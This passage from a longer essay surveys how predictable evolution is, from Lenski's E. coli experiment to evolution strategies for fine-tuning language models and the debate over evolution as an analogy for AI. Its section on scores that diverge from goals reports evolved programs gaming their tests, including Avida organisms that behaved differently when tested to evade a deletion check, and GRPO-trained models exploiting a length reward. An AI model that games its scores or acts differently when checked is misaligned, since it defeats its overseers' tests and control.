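*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) and other studies have since explained much of what happened. In the original strain, using citrate would have been slightly helpful. But mutations that improved growth on glucose helped far more in the early generations, so cells with those mutations outcompeted any rare citrate users. The same mutations then made using citrate harmful. Further changes, some of them apparently adaptations to acetate, a waste product of glucose, made it slightly helpful again. By then the big improvements on glucose had run out, so weak citrate users survived long enough to become strong ones.

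Critics dispute how much this depended on history. The letter *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* describes experiments in which citrate was the only food. Bacteria that could use it arose repeatedly, within 12 to 100 generations, through the same class of mutation as in Lenski's population. A gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell was duplicated, and one copy landed next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.

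Both results can be right. A cell that uses citrate poorly gains little from doing so while glucose is available. When citrate is the only food, even poor use lets the cell grow rather than starve. The critics' experiments show that the mutation itself is not extraordinarily rare, but they don't explain why restarts from late samples succeeded and restarts from early ones failed. They also show how much a forecast depends on the environment, since the same innovation took 15 years in one medium and days or weeks in another.

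### Adaptation, chance and history

In 1995 Travisano and colleagues used Lenski's bacteria to measure how much the outcome of evolution depends on a population's history. They took one clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and started three new populations from each clone. All 36 then evolved for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

This design separates adaptation, chance and history. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clones start with an average fitness of 1.0 on maltose. The three descendants of clone A end at 1.29, 1.30 and 1.31, and those of clone B at 1.19, 1.20 and 1.21. The rise of the overall average to 1.25 is adaptation. The small spread within each trio is chance, because its members had the same ancestor and environment. The gap of 0.1 between the trios is far too large to be due to chance, so it comes from history.

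In the real experiment, the clones differed greatly in fitness on maltose at the start, but their descendants soon converged as selection largely erased the effect of history on fitness. Later experiments often gave the same result, although genetic traces of the past tended to remain. Convergence was weaker when the populations had spent longer apart or had lived in more different environments. Strains of *E. coli* from different host animals, for example, adapted to glucose at different rates.

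Digital organisms also adapt quickly when researchers move them to a new environment, and they soon lose the ability to perform computations that no longer earn a reward. The more the new environment differs from the old one, the less history matters, probably because a large improvement shared by all populations outweighs the differences they started with.

Knowing a population's history may help predict its evolution, but some parts of that history are more useful than others. Smith, Smith and colleagues found in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that both distant ancestry and recent adaptation affect fitness, but that only recent adaptation produces predictable patterns.

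### Why identical populations diverge

Selection is systematic, but the mutations it acts on arise at random. A helpful mutation may take thousands of generations to occur, and it can die out before it spreads. In the standard model, a new mutation that raises fitness by 1 percent has only about a 2 percent chance of becoming established, because at first so few individuals carry it. Two identical populations will therefore usually acquire improvements in a different order.

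*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that evolution depends on its own history when a mutation helps only in the presence of certain earlier ones. The order of mutations can then affect how fit a population becomes. Suppose mutation A raises fitness by 10 percent and mutation B raises it by 5 percent. B also makes possible a third mutation, C, for a total gain of 30 percent, but B and C are both harmful in a cell that already has A. A population that gets A first stops at 10 percent, while one that gets B first can reach 30 percent. Their fitness after the first mutation would not predict which population ends up ahead.

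Something similar happened in another of Lenski's populations, where one lineage eventually displaced a rival that had been fitter early on. A prediction based on their early fitness would have been wrong. When researchers restarted the competition from frozen samples, the eventual winners were more likely to acquire large improvements, because of an interaction between mutations in two places in the genome.

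Fitness can also depend on what the rest of the population is doing. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, small robots with blue lights evolved to find food and avoid poison. When some robots had evolved to approach blue lights as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up next to the poison, so a signal that helped one generation could harm a later one.

Feedback of this kind can defeat prediction even without any randomness. Suppose a variant does well when rare and badly when common, so that its fitness relative to the population's average is 3.9 × (1 − its share of the population). Its share then changes each generation by a fixed rule:

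next share = 3.9 × share × (1 − share)

If one population starts with the variant at 40 percent and another at 40.1 percent, their shares are still close after five generations, at 57 and 55 percent. After 14 generations they are 60 and 37 percent. Mathematicians call a system chaotic when tiny differences grow like this. Measuring the starting share ten times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about five generations. The example assumes very strong selection, and feedback does not always lead to chaos. If the 3.9 were 2.5, the share would settle at 60 percent from either starting point.

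Organisms also alter the environment that selects them. When one population of *E. coli* began to use citrate, its waste products built up in the flask and changed the conditions for every cell there. Many of the other populations split into two or more coexisting lineages, although the researchers had started them all in the simplest environment they could arrange, with one main food and no other species. A forecaster would have to predict both how the environment changes and how the organisms respond, and each depends on the other.

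### Scores that come apart from goals

Even when people choose what to reward, they may not be able to predict where evolution will go. Lehman and colleagues collected evidence of this by asking researchers who work with digital evolution for first-hand accounts of surprises. They received 90 and published 32.

Many of these surprises came from a score that did not quite measure what the researcher wanted. Sims rewarded his virtual creatures for speed, and in his early attempts they grew tall and rigid and fell over, because falling is fast. Later creatures learned to walk and hop. In another project, an evolutionary algorithm called GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In a third case, the score came from comparing each program's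 output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and it and many others then received perfect scores.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good guide once people are under pressure to maximise it. It arises in evolutionary algorithms because the search is likely to reach whichever high-scoring design is easiest to find by chance. If one random program in a million exploits a flaw in the score and one in a billion does the intended job, the search will usually find the exploit first. People used to engineered designs can misjudge which designs are easy to reach. Two researchers evolved wheeled robots to drive towards a light and expected the textbook solution, which steers smoothly from side to side. Many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. Spinning looked inefficient, but a huge range of settings produced it,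 whereas the textbook solution needed a delicate balance. The spinning robots also coped better with high speeds and with differences between their motors.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria ran into a harder version of the problem in Avida. He tried to stop organisms from evolving to replicate faster so that he could study in isolation how they evolve to withstand high mutation rates. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise.

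Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while the normal environment supplied random ones. Some mutants had evolved code that stopped replication when those particular numbers arrived, so they survived the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. This required no notion of being tested, because the deletion rule itself selected for mutants that were slow in the test and fast outside it.

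Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs too. This helped, but replication rates kept rising slowly. Organisms had evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up replication. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and its unmutated offspring were not tested because the system tested only new mutants. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleted any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

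The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) cites this case as a warning that people may be unable to steer self-replicating AI by controlling which systems survive. His account leaves out Ofria's final fix, which makes the problem look more hopeless than it was. Ofria regained control, but only after two failures. His system was also simple enough for him to measure every organism while the system ran.

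In other cases the score was fine, but evolution achieved it in a surprising way. In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. He used a reconfigurable chip, whose components a computer can rewire, and tested each design on the physical chip instead of in a simulation. After 5,000 generations, one design did the job perfectly.

Thompson had hoped for that much, but the circuit was unlike anything an engineer would draw. When he disabled components that were not connected to the main circuit, its performance got worse, apparently because they influenced the rest through subtle electromagnetic effects. The circuit also depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. Engineers normally treat such a chip as a set of switches and ignore its other physical properties, so that a design will work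 on any copy. Thompson's procedure allowed any physical effect that raised the score, and the score didn't include performance on a second chip or in a warmer room.

Evolution can remove the variation it depends on. Researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates, expecting this to improve the search. Instead, the rates fell to zero and adaptation stopped, because most mutations are harmful and organisms that avoided them did better in the short run. In Lenski's bacteria, half the populations evolved high mutation rates and improved faster than the rest. A rule that selection always favours low mutation rates, or always favours high ones, would have been wrong about one of these systems.

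The 32 stories do not show how often such surprises happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and published the best ones. They suggest a survey to find out. They also note that researchers develop better intuitions with experience but still get comical results when they try something new. In most of the stories, the scores looked excellent, so someone had to watch what had evolved to notice the flaw. Noticing a flaw this way would be harder if the design were too complicated for anyone to follow.

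### What biologists can forecast

Biologists have done best at forecasting how fast fitness will rise. The 12 bacterial populations improved quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and two formulas fit the first 50,000 generations fairly well. In one, fitness approaches a ceiling about 70 percent above the ancestor's. The other is a power law, which keeps rising without limit:

fitness relative to the ancestor = (0.00515 × generations + 1)^0.095

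When the power law was fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it accurately predicted fitness in the later ones, while the formula with a ceiling predicted too little improvement. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then measured the gain from generation 50,000 to 60,000. It averaged 2.7 percent, more than the 1.7 percent predicted by the power law or the 0.5 percent predicted by the formula with a ceiling. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* found that the power law was the most probable of several models for some yeast data sets, but could not rule out the others.

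The curve is predictable because it sums the effects of many mutations, much as an insurer can predict the number of claims without knowing who will make them. Each new mutation tends to help less in a fitter cell, and helpful mutations in different lineages compete with one another. Neither effect depends on which genes are involved. But the test covered only nine of the 12 populations. It left out the citrate users, the population that changed most, because the standard method of measuring fitness no longer worked on them.

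The main selection pressures are often foreseeable too. In *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026) grew fission yeast for 10,000 generations in covered, unshaken plates. Oxygen is scarce there, so anyone might have guessed that the yeast would adapt to low oxygen. All ten surviving populations became fitter, and most of the genes that mutated in more than one population help cells cope with a lack of oxygen or with the damage that can follow.

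The genes involved were harder to predict, and the record of budding yeast was a poor guide to how fission yeast would adapt. Budding yeast had already evolved in identical conditions, and the two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes, but they adapted mainly through different ones. Fission yeast also improved less, although it started out less fit and so seemed to have more room for improvement. N'Guessan and colleagues suspect that budding yeast benefits from a long history of living without oxygen.

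The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has made the strongest case that evolution is predictable. He argues from convergence that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." Plants in dry places have repeatedly evolved forms of photosynthesis that save water. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the carnivores and twice in other mammals. In *Evolution* (2010), he adds that bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of simple cells, separately evolved a rotating motor for swimming.

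Blount and colleagues accept that convergence is more common than most biologists once thought, but they think it is hard to count, because people notice the lineages that evolved sabre teeth and have no list of those that faced the same conditions and didn't. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both eat grubs from inside wood, but woodpeckers evolved a hammering beak, while the aye-aye evolved chiselling teeth and a long, thin finger. In New Zealand, where bats were the only native land mammals, the animals that evolved included giant flightless birds, flightless parrots and a bat that forages on the ground.

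Whether a case counts as convergence also depends on how specifically one describes what evolved. Blount and colleagues list elephants and octopuses among the animal types that evolved only once, yet both are standard examples of intelligence evolving independently. "Some large-brained animal will evolve" is a much safer prediction than "an octopus will evolve" because many different animals would make it true.

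Over short periods, forecasters can do better than this, because they can work with variants that already exist. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* found that the strains' initial fitness largely predicted which would win in the long run. Influenza forecasts also start from existing variants. The World Health Organization recommends vaccine strains more than six months before the flu season. Scientists compare virus samples from around the world, see which branches of the virus's family tree are growing, and check whether new mutations alter the parts that antibodies recognise. This usually gives a useful guess about the coming season, though vaccines are sometimes a poor match. The same method can't predict which strain will circulate in ten years.

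With drug resistance, even the mechanism can be predictable. Bacteria that cause tuberculosis nearly always become resistant to the drug rifampicin through mutations in one short stretch of a single gene, which codes for part of the protein that the drug blocks. Laboratories can therefore test for resistance by examining that stretch. This is predictable because the bacteria have few ways to escape the drug, and doctors have seen them in many patients. There are probably far more possible designs for a mind, and a first attempt to evolve one would have no record of earlier attempts.

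## Neural networks evolved and trained: blind variation compared with gradient descent

Blind variation and gradient descent can both adjust the same neural network, so researchers can compare them on one task. Since 2025, several groups have improved language models with billions of parameters using only random changes and scores. Before then, neuroevolution, the evolution of neural networks, had worked on networks with a few million parameters, while gradient descent trained networks thousands of times larger. The comparison therefore seemed hardly worth making for large networks.

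### One score against billions of slopes

Gradient descent computes a slope for every parameter, while testing a randomly changed network yields only one score. Most of a random change is also irrelevant, because a random direction in *d* dimensions typically has only about 1/√*d* of its length along the direction of steepest improvement. For a network with 7 billion parameters, that is about one part in 84,000.

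An evolution strategy tries to recover the useful part by averaging over many random changes. The version used in most recent work on language models runs as follows:

1. Start from a parent network with parameters θ.
2. Make *N* copies and add a different list of random numbers, ε, to each one's parameters, after multiplying it by a small scale σ.
3. Score every copy.
4. Convert each score into *Z*, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average of the copies.
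5. Move the parent, discard the copies and repeat.

The move in the last step is

new θ = θ + (α/*N*) × (*Z*1 ε1 + *Z*2 ε2 + … + *ZN* ε*N*)

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose three copies answer 40, 50 and 60 questions correctly. Their *Z* values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the parent moves towards the third copy's random numbers, away from the first copy's, and ignores the second's.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split this step into a signal, which points along the slope, and noise at right angles to it. On a smooth slope with accurate scores, the average lengths are

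signal = α

noise ≈ α × √((*d* − 1)/*N*)

The noise doubles when a model has four times as many parameters, and halving it again takes four times as many copies. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the noise is about 15,000 times as large as the signal. Making the two equal would take about 7 billion copies for every step. By this arithmetic, it should be impossible to tune a large language model with random changes.

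### Games, walking robots and rediscovered learning rules

Neuroevolution had its early successes in reinforcement learning, where a network acts, receives a reward, and changes so that rewarded actions become more likely. Gradient descent has less of an advantage there. If a simulated robot falls over after a thousand movements, it gets one poor score, with no indication of which movement caused the fall. Researchers can use calculus to work out how to make any movement more or less likely, but not whether that change would have kept the robot upright.

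In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that an evolution strategy could compete with reinforcement learning on Atari games and simulated walking robots. It took them ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk, with tests running on more than a thousand processors at once. The method suits parallel computing because each machine can regenerate the others' random numbers from a shared starting number, so the machines only need to exchange scores.

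Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber used a method closer to biology the same year. Their genetic algorithm copied the best networks with random mutations and did no averaging. It evolved networks with about four million parameters that played Atari games competitively. On a few games, even picking the best of many random networks worked well, which suggests that those games were easier than they looked. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio had reached the same conclusion in 2001 about other benchmarks that random guessing could solve.

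Selection can also work on the learning procedure instead of the parameters. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved short programs with three parts, which set up a memory, made a prediction and learned from an example. The programs started empty, and mutations added, removed or changed basic mathematical operations. The researchers scored each program on how well it learned small tasks. Selection rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent. On simplified image-recognition tasks, it also found refinements that researchers already used, such as averaging the parameters over time.

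So blind variation can discover gradient descent. But the tasks were small, and the researchers had supplied the three-part structure and a set of useful operations, including matrix multiplication. The main results were also methods people already knew.

### Tuning language models without gradients

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the network to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, developers adapt it to particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Most of the recent experiments use evolution in place of reinforcement learning in the second stage.

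Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned seven open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used only 30 copies per step, while earlier evolution strategies had used a thousand or more on far smaller networks. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

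They compared the evolution strategy with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The evolution strategy did best on all seven models. It raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO, and usually matched their final accuracy with less than a fifth of the tests. On the smallest model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 0.1 percent to at most 0.5 percent, while the evolution strategy raised it to 14.4 percent.

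A group at Berkeley could not reproduce this advantage. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same evolution strategy against GRPO on two models and four sets of mathematical problems. GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. Two of the models and one of the tasks appear in both papers:

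| Model, on Countdown | Source | Evolution strategy | GRPO (best setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The disagreement is mostly about GRPO, whose accuracy on the same Qwen model was 14.8 percent in one laboratory and 56.4 percent in the other. The evolution strategy's result on Llama hardly changed. Abdi and colleagues mention differences in software, settings and evaluation as possible causes. An evolution strategy can evidently come close to well-run reinforcement learning on many of these tasks, but much of its large lead in the first paper was probably due to a weak GRPO baseline.

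Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged what the model already knew. While fine-tuning the Qwen model on Countdown, they tested it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge. With the evolution strategy, the Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best. It stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO, which had left roughly 95 percent of them almost unchanged.

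The formula for the noise predicts this kind of drift, because nearly all of each step goes in irrelevant directions. Dailey and colleagues report that Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the total drift matches that of a random walk to within a few percent. A network's parameters can move a long way without much change in what it does. The evidence on forgetting is thinner, because it comes from one model and one test of older skills. On a different task, Qiu and colleagues found that a larger model's answers stayed closer to the original model's when it was trained with the evolution strategy than with GRPO.

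That other task was to answer questions briefly. The reward depended only on the length of the answer, so it was open to the sort of exploit that evolutionary algorithms have often found. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. A small penalty for departing from the original model did not prevent this, but a larger one did. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, even without a penalty, though the researchers made only four runs with each setting. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the evolution strategy rewards a whole neighbourhood of slightly different networks, so an exploit that works only with one exact set of weights scores badly on average. This resembles the survival of the flattest. It does not protect against an exploit that survives small changes, such as GenProg's empty list.

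Scoring many versions of a large network is slow if each one needs its own billions of random numbers. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced a shortcut called EGGROLL. For a typical layer with a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, EGGROLL draws two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplies them together to fill the grid, instead of drawing 16.8 million. This makes training about a hundred times faster with large populations. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that the shortcut adds about 0.1 percent to the variance of the step at this width. They also introduced a version that needs one test per random change instead of two, which improved on EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings given the same running time.

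Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35 percent accuracy on Countdown, while GRPO reached 23 percent on the same hardware in the same time. They also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, from 7 to 33 percent in 12 hours on 32 graphics processors. Its score on another competition rose only from 11 to 13 percent. Both models were RWKV models, which use little memory while running, so the computer can test many copies at once. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally.

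### Why thirty copies were enough

It is unclear how a step that is 15,000 parts noise to one part signal can improve a network. Dailey and colleagues found an even odder result when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through training, all 30 copies were worse than their parent at nearly every step, yet the parent kept improving.

In a space with many dimensions, random changes of this kind all have almost the same length. Every copy therefore loses about the same amount of performance from its changes, and the remaining differences between the copies give some information about direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parent solves 600 puzzles and the copies solve between 480 and 500. The copy that solves 500 is much worse than its parent, but its random changes probably point slightly toward better performance, while those of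 the copy that solves 480 point slightly away from it.

With the settings in this experiment, averaging also makes the parent's step only about one-eleventh as long as the change to each copy. The damage from a random disturbance grows roughly with the square of its length, so the parent has less than a hundredth of the damage and keeps the gain.

If the scores are accurate, the expected improvement per step is approximately

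gain = α × slope − α² × total curvature / (2*N*)

The total curvature measures how sharply performance falls as the network moves away from its current parameters, summed over all directions. A larger population shrinks only the second term. Once that term is small, adding more copies doesn't help, which happened at a population of about 30 in the Sudoku experiment. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a network with billions of parameters can still tolerate a lot of noise if performance hardly changes in most directions.

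Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, hypothesize that a small number of directions determine performance on a new task, and that this number does not grow in proportion to the size of the model. On models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they found that small populations still contained useful changes. They did not measure the curvature directly, but the idea fits older results. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed that adjusting a fairly small number of random combinations of parameters can work about as well as adjusting every parameter separately. Morris and colleagues (2026) taught a model mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 parameters.

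The noise still does harm over time. Liang and colleagues observed that a model's reward often rises, peaks and then declines if training continues with the same settings. They think the few important directions improve quickly, while random drift in the many others slowly accumulates. Reward also rose and then declined with GRPO, though less clearly.

*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that very small populations can also fail for a simpler reason. With two copies, the *Z* values are always 1 and −1, whether one copy solved one more problem than the other or a hundred more, so the size of the step does not depend on how informative the comparison was.

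*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the plain method "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, arguing that differences in score do not show that the search has found anything close to the best direction. It proposes searching only among combinations of directions that gradient descent has already found. This makes the variation informed, so any improvement would no longer be the result of blind variation.

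Dailey and colleagues tested some alternatives to the averaged step. With smaller random changes, copies sometimes beat their parent, but the parent learned more slowly because small irregularities in the scores hid the differences between good and bad directions. Moving the parent a short way towards the best copy worked, but less well than the weighted average.

This kind of evolution strategy differs from natural selection. None of the 30 copies survives, and the next parent moves away from copies that score badly, whereas no animal inherits the opposite of a failed sibling's mutations. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, if the random changes are small enough, the average step approaches the true gradient as the network grows, so the method in effect estimates the gradient from blind trials. Copying the winners with fresh mutations, as organisms do, has a weaker record on language models.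 Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 attempt to tune 9.5 million parameters that way, which did worse than gradient descent.

### What pretraining has already done

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of randomly changed copies of a pretrained model in a single round, with no successive updates. They scored each copy once, kept the best 50 and decided every answer by a vote among them. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy on models of up to 8 billion parameters. On a cluster of 200 processors, a run with 2,000 copies took 3.2 minutes and brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 70 percent on Countdown.

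The vote accounts for part of this success. When Gan and Isola applied a vote over 50 answers to the other methods as well, those methods reached about 79 percent on Countdown. Some of the gains were also superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19 percentage points of the improvement came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12 came from questions it had got wrong.

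Random guessing worked only on models that gradient descent had already trained. On networks with random parameters, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. Random guessing also failed on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with about 0.1 billion parameters, and began to work well at around 1.5 billion parameters. The share of random changes that improved a model rose steadily with its size. Most of the improved copies did better on one kind of task and worse on others.

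Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a toy network that predicts the next point on a curve. Training on many kinds of curve put the network close to many useful behaviours, so small random changes made it continue a line in many different ways, some of them right. Without training, the changes had almost no effect on the shape of its predictions. After training on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect on lines, so the changes could not improve it.

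The fine-tuning experiments resemble the cases in evolutionary theory where a gene duplicates and selection starts a few changes away from something that works. Gradient descent, with the help of human writing, had already done the long part of the search before the blind variation began. Gan and Isola also found that the benefit of more guesses levels off, and they suspect that skills far from those of the original model would again be hard to find by guessing.

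Sarkar and colleagues also used an evolution strategy to train a small language model from random parameters, with populations of up to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the model's error on unseen text was 3.40 bits per character, lower than the 3.58 bits of a transformer of similar size that they trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. The model did far worse with a population of two, so the small populations that are enough for fine-tuning were not enough here.

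This is the best evidence so far that blind variation can train a language model from scratch, but it is modest. The evolutionary run took about 180 times as many processor-hours as the gradient descent run. The two networks also had different designs, and the transformer was trained with the plainest form of gradient descent, which developers rarely use for transformers. An error of 3.40 bits is also high. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that knowing only how often each English letter follows each other letter is enough to reach about 3.3 bits. He used a simpler alphabet, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests the evolved model was far from writing a sensible paragraph.

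The computation required is less of an obstacle for tiny networks and easy tasks. Dailey and colleagues used 16 copies of the network at each step to train one with 60,000 random parameters to recognise handwritten digits. No one has published a comparable result for a network large enough to hold a conversation.

### Gradient-trained models as evidence

Even if blind variation cannot yet produce a capable language model from nothing, we may still learn something about minds without designers from the models that gradient descent produces. Engineers choose the network's architecture, the data and the training procedure. Gradient descent then sets billions of parameters over a few months. Nobody writes the mechanisms that let the finished model follow an argument or find a fault in a program, and researchers understand only some of them.

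These models now do some expert work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best system scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The same month, a research system built on another Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. However, when Epoch AI tested six recent models that month on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

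The models show that a process without understanding can assemble abilities that no one knows how to write down. That supports Dennett's idea of competence without comprehension with a second example besides evolution. The models also bear on whether small improvements can lead to intelligence, because gradient descent chooses each step using only the slope at the current parameters. Small steps can evidently lead from random parameters to expert work, at least in large networks that learn from text. An evolution strategy estimates the same slopes and could in principle follow much the same route, but it would need far more computation.

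The route depends on human text, though. Training a network to predict the next word rewards every small advance, from spelling to grammar to the next line of a proof. Billions of people, who already had minds, created this series of graded tests by writing things down. Natural selection had no such examples, and neither would an artificial world populated only by digital organisms.

Human design also contributed. The transformer was one of many architectures that people tried, and they understood a good deal about why earlier ones failed. Gradient descent is also not selection, so its success does not show that selection would succeed on the same network. The models are good evidence for premise 1's claim that the process that shapes a mind does not need understanding, but weak evidence that selection acting on software could quickly produce a capable mind on its own.

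### The dispute over the evolution analogy

Writers on AI safety disagree about which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes separates the usual analogy into three claims. The first is that an automated outer process searches for an inner one, as evolution found the brain. The second is that the outer process does most of the design work, and people are left trying to understand the result. The third is that the inner process does not need the outer one to keep running in order to act intelligently, just as a person can answer a question without waiting for further generations to evolve.

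Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not fit all three. He prefers to compare the human genome to the code engineers write, learning during a lifetime to training, and the adult's thinking to the trained model. In this comparison, the only counterpart to evolution is the engineers.

One of his reasons is that the Wright brothers studied soaring birds but did not breed aeroplanes, and people likewise invented every well-known learning algorithm. Another is that automated search works best when candidates are quick to run and too complicated for a person to write, as with programs that recognise trucks in photographs. But learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles, and testing one properly can occupy a large computer for weeks.

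*AutoML-Zero* qualifies the historical argument because it found learning algorithms by automated search. Byrnes allowed that there might be exceptions, but knew of none that had led to the best available results. *AutoML-Zero* does little to weaken the argument about computation, since its search was feasible only because the tasks were tiny.

His forecast about the trained model has held up less well. He thought a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, lacked a kind of learning that AGI would need, in which the system keeps revising its knowledge while it works on a problem. Later language models can do much more than GPT-3, often by writing out long chains of reasoning, even though gradient descent doesn't update them while they work. They come closer than he expected to his description of an inner process that is intelligent by itself. It is still debatable whether they amount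 to AGI.

Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI abilities, partly because human abilities grew so quickly after a long, slow evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope replies that evolution only shapes the rules by which animals learn, and that what each animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. In his account, human progress sped up when culture let people pass on some of what they had learned.

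He roughly estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection updates the genome once. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. He argues that AI training has no similar store of lost learning to recover, because developers put most of their computation into one large run and keep the result. He still thinks rapid progress could come from AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data.

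The figure of 100,000 deserves little weight because it assumes that one update of a brain is worth at least as much as a whole generation of selection. Under Hledík and colleagues' limit, a generation can add hundreds of bits in a large population. Pope's main point holds even if the ratio is much smaller. The time evolution took to produce human abilities includes a very long period in which almost all learning was wasted, so it is a poor measure of how hard those abilities are to learn.

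Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, keep more of the analogy. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), they describe natural selection and gradient descent as optimisers that blindly adjust inner parts until the outward behaviour is right. They think the two processes are alike in that neither guarantees any particular inner workings. They doubt that even rerunning evolution from the jellyfish stage would produce creatures with human values, and they expect a different optimiser to produce something even stranger.

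Yudkowsky and Soares also say the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent fails because evolved instructions for building a brain have to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, takes up around a thousand times as much space as the genome. They think the small genome pushed evolution towards simple solutions. In their example, genes for real friendship were a compact way of making people seem like good friends, while a trained network has room for a huge number of separate patterns of conversation.

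The narrow genome may also have had an advantage. Selection can change how the whole brain develops, whereas gradient descent only adjusts the weights within a fixed architecture. Llama 3.1, for example, has 126 layers and can perform only about 500 operations in sequence before producing each word or part of a word. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested this limit as a possible reason why the models of 2024 seemed shallow, but called it a wild guess. They found the models of 2025 less shallow, partly because models that reason in writing can build on their own earlier words to get past the limit.

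These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages. Gradient descent gives a learner knowledge and skills without understanding them. Evolution also designed the learner, and for artificial minds people have done nearly all of that design work. The experiment closest to the original argument would have blind selection design a learning system that rivals the transformer. The nearest attempt so far is *AutoML-Zero*, which produced two-layer networks.

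## Selection among programs written by language models

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random, and most random changes to a program break it. In a newer kind of evolutionary algorithm, a language model writes the changes. Such systems have improved on published results in mathematics, and one wrote a rule that assigns jobs to machines across Google's data centres. Researchers disagree about how much of this success comes from selection and how much from the language model's training.

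### How the loop works

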